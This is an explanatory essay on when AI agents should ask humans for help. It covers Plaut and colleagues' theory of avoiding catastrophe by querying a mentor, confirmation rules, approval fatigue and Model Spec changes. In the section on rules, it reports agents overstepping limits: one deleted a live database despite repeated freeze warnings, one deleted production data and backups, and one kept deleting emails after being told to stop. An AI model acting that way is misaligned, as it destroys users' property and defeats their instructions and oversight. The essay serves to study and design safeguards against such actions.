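When payoffs are multiplied across rounds, a payoff of 0.999 in every round gives a product of only about 0.37 after 1,000 rounds, and a single payoff of zero makes the total zero whatever happens afterwards. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, so an agent can make up for a bad round by doing well later. Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was.

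The agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

The researchers prove that for any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero, there are problems in which catastrophe becomes nearly certain as the number of rounds grows, even though the mentor it asks is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next.

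For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the dangerous action in about 450,000 rounds. If the constant in the generalization rule is 1, the average risk in each of these rounds is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about 1 in 77,000. It would have to ask in most of the sections to do much better, and the proof adds more sections as the number of rounds grows.

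### When an agent can ask less over time

The mentor in that proof follows no pattern from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues get a much better result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways, and for two possible actions the definitions are:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class includes a policy for every possible combination of actions.
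- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, if the learner hears the right answer each time.

Policies of the form "shut down above a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of only 1, because none of them shuts down at one temperature and keeps running at a higher one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick another temperature between those the learner knows about.

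The guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are spread out enough that no adversary can concentrate them where the agent is most likely to be wrong. Spreading out the situations makes the temperature policies learnable.

To limit how often it makes mistakes, the agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. To limit how dangerous any one mistake can be, it also compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. If none is close enough, it asks.

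Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The regret covers the whole run, so the agent's total chance of catastrophe comes close to the mentor's, even if the mentor's is high.

### The extension to irreversible changes

A useful robot must do more than avoid catastrophe, since one that never moves might be perfectly safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore study agents that must also earn rewards when their actions can have permanent effects. In their example, an agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can learn which is which by trying them, because it gets only one attempt.

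Many earlier studies compared the agent with a reference policy in the states the agent had reached. By that standard, an agent that has caused an irreversible disaster can still score well, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor from the same point and let each follow its own path. An agent that makes the wrong choice at the start then falls behind the mentor at every later step.

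Their proof has three stages:

1. They take a learning method that hears the right answer in every round and convert it into one that learns only when it asks.
2. They add the rule about asking in unfamiliar situations, which gives a method that avoids catastrophe.
3. They show that any method with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor.

The third stage works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that fits the assumptions. Under some of these functions, straying from the mentor's path is in effect the catastrophe. An agent that is safe under those functions reaches states much like the mentor's and earns similar rewards.

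The result shows that an agent can in principle learn to work alone in a world where some mistakes are permanent. But the researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do, and it must be given the class of policies the mentor might follow. Part of the algorithm also requires a great deal of computation.

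The guarantee is also weak when situations are complicated. If n is the number of features needed to describe a situation, the upper limit on the rate of questions shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving this limit takes 16 times as many rounds with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten. An agent may ask less often than the limit allows, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

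The rule's most serious problem with unclear instructions is that it assumes the agent can observe everything that determines the mentor's action. Suppose the owner says "get rid of the old papers" on Monday and means "shred", then says the same on Friday about similar papers and means "archive". The two situations look nearly identical to the robot, so it treats Friday's as familiar and shreds the papers without asking. The rule detects new situations, but an instruction can still be ambiguous after the robot has heard it many times.

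These papers also don't assign a penalty to asking a question. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of questions as separate goals because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. Their theorems therefore don't determine whether a robot should interrupt its owner's meeting to ask a question.

### Rules that don't depend on the agent's judgment

Some irreversible mistakes don't come from ambiguous instructions. In July 2025, a programming agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. According to Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), the agent ignored 11 warnings in capital letters about a freeze on changes. The instructions were already clear, so a better guess at what the user meant wouldn't have saved the database, but a control outside the agent that blocked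 the deletion would have.

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes two later cases. In April 2026, a company founder reported that a coding agent had deleted the firm's production database and all its backups with a single request to a cloud provider. Two months earlier, an agent had started deleting the emails of a Meta employee who works on AI, and carried on after she told it to stop. Lambert argues that an instruction is only one of many influences on a model, and that the program around the model should enforce the limits.

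A simple rule would require the user's confirmation before any deletion, payment or message to another person. The agent can follow this rule without estimating how confident it is in each action. If the user catches the mistakes, the rule is worthwhile on average when the share of these actions that are wrong is greater than c/L, where c is the loss from interrupting the user with a question and L is the loss from a wrong action. If c is 1 and L is 10,000, more than one action in 10,000 must be wrong. A designer can be fairly sure that an agent makes mistakes more often than that without knowing which actions are wrong.

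A rule that the agent must confirm every deletion covers both the company's database and a temporary file the agent created a minute ago. Suppose each confirmation counts as a loss of 1, wrongly deleting a temporary file counts as a loss of 5, and the agent gets one deletion in a hundred wrong. Confirming 1,000 such deletions then loses 1,000 to avoid a loss of 50. Calculating case by case whether to ask would avoid nearly all these questions, but it fails when the agent misjudges the stakes or its own certainty.

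OpenAI's guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, mostly rely on the model's judgment. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

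OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The new text has the model seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with the user if they might not endorse their own request on reflection. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, the model must also treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test. Without this rule, an agent that mistook a live database for a copy might delete it.

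Another change lets users override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may make little practical difference. Users who are tired of warnings can now turn them off, which respects their preferences but removes protection from people who underestimate the danger.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, have other controls. According to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Claude Code's auto mode similarly has a classifier that blocks irreversible actions. These controls don't rely entirely on the acting model to recognise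 its own mistakes.

### Approval fatigue

The main argument against confirmation rules is that people stop reading the requests. Digital Applied cites a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which people clicked through 70.2 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, and a 2020 review which found that attention to a repeated warning declines after two or three exposures. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent approval requests frustrate users of OpenAI's coding agent, some of whom then switch to a mode with no enforced rules. Many experienced users of Claude Code also let it work without approvals.

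People may read a question about their own database more carefully than a browser warning, which interrupts something they are trying to do. Some people who clicked through the warnings may also have had good reason to trust the site. But if people pay less attention as requests become more common, asking them to confirm harmless actions makes the important confirmations less effective.

Supporters of confirmation rules reply that the rules can be limited to very few actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Ten of the actions are irreversible, and a mistake in one of these causes a loss of 1,000. A mistake in any of the other 190 causes a loss of 5. The user catches 90 percent of mistakes when the agent asks for confirmation ten times a day, but only 30 percent when it asks 200 times. Each request adds a loss of 1.

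| Actions that need confirmation | Cost of requests | Expected loss from remaining mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| All 200 | 200 | 76.7 | 276.7 |
| The ten irreversible ones | 10 | 19.5 | 29.5 |

Confirming every action is worse than confirming none, but confirming only the irreversible ones reduces the total by almost three quarters. If the user caught only 30 percent of mistakes, the total under that rule would be 89.5, which is still better than having no rule. These numbers are invented, but Digital Applied similarly concludes that whether to ask or act should depend on whether the user can undo the action.

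Irreversible actions are hard to list by name because whether an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances. A deleted database can be restored from a recent backup, but not if the same request also deletes the backups. Overwriting a file can destroy as much as deleting it, but a rule about deletion might not cover overwriting. The program that enforces the rule therefore has to check what would remain after the action.

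The wording of a confirmation request also matters. "This will permanently delete the customer database and its three backups" lets the user compare the agent's interpretation with what they meant. "Allow this command?" gives them little chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood them.

Designers can make more actions reversible. A computer can move deleted files to a recycle bin and empty it after 30 days, an email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and an agent can schedule a payment for the next day so the user has time to cancel it. The agent can then act on its best guess and let the user correct it, as long as it can't empty the bin or shorten the delays on its own.
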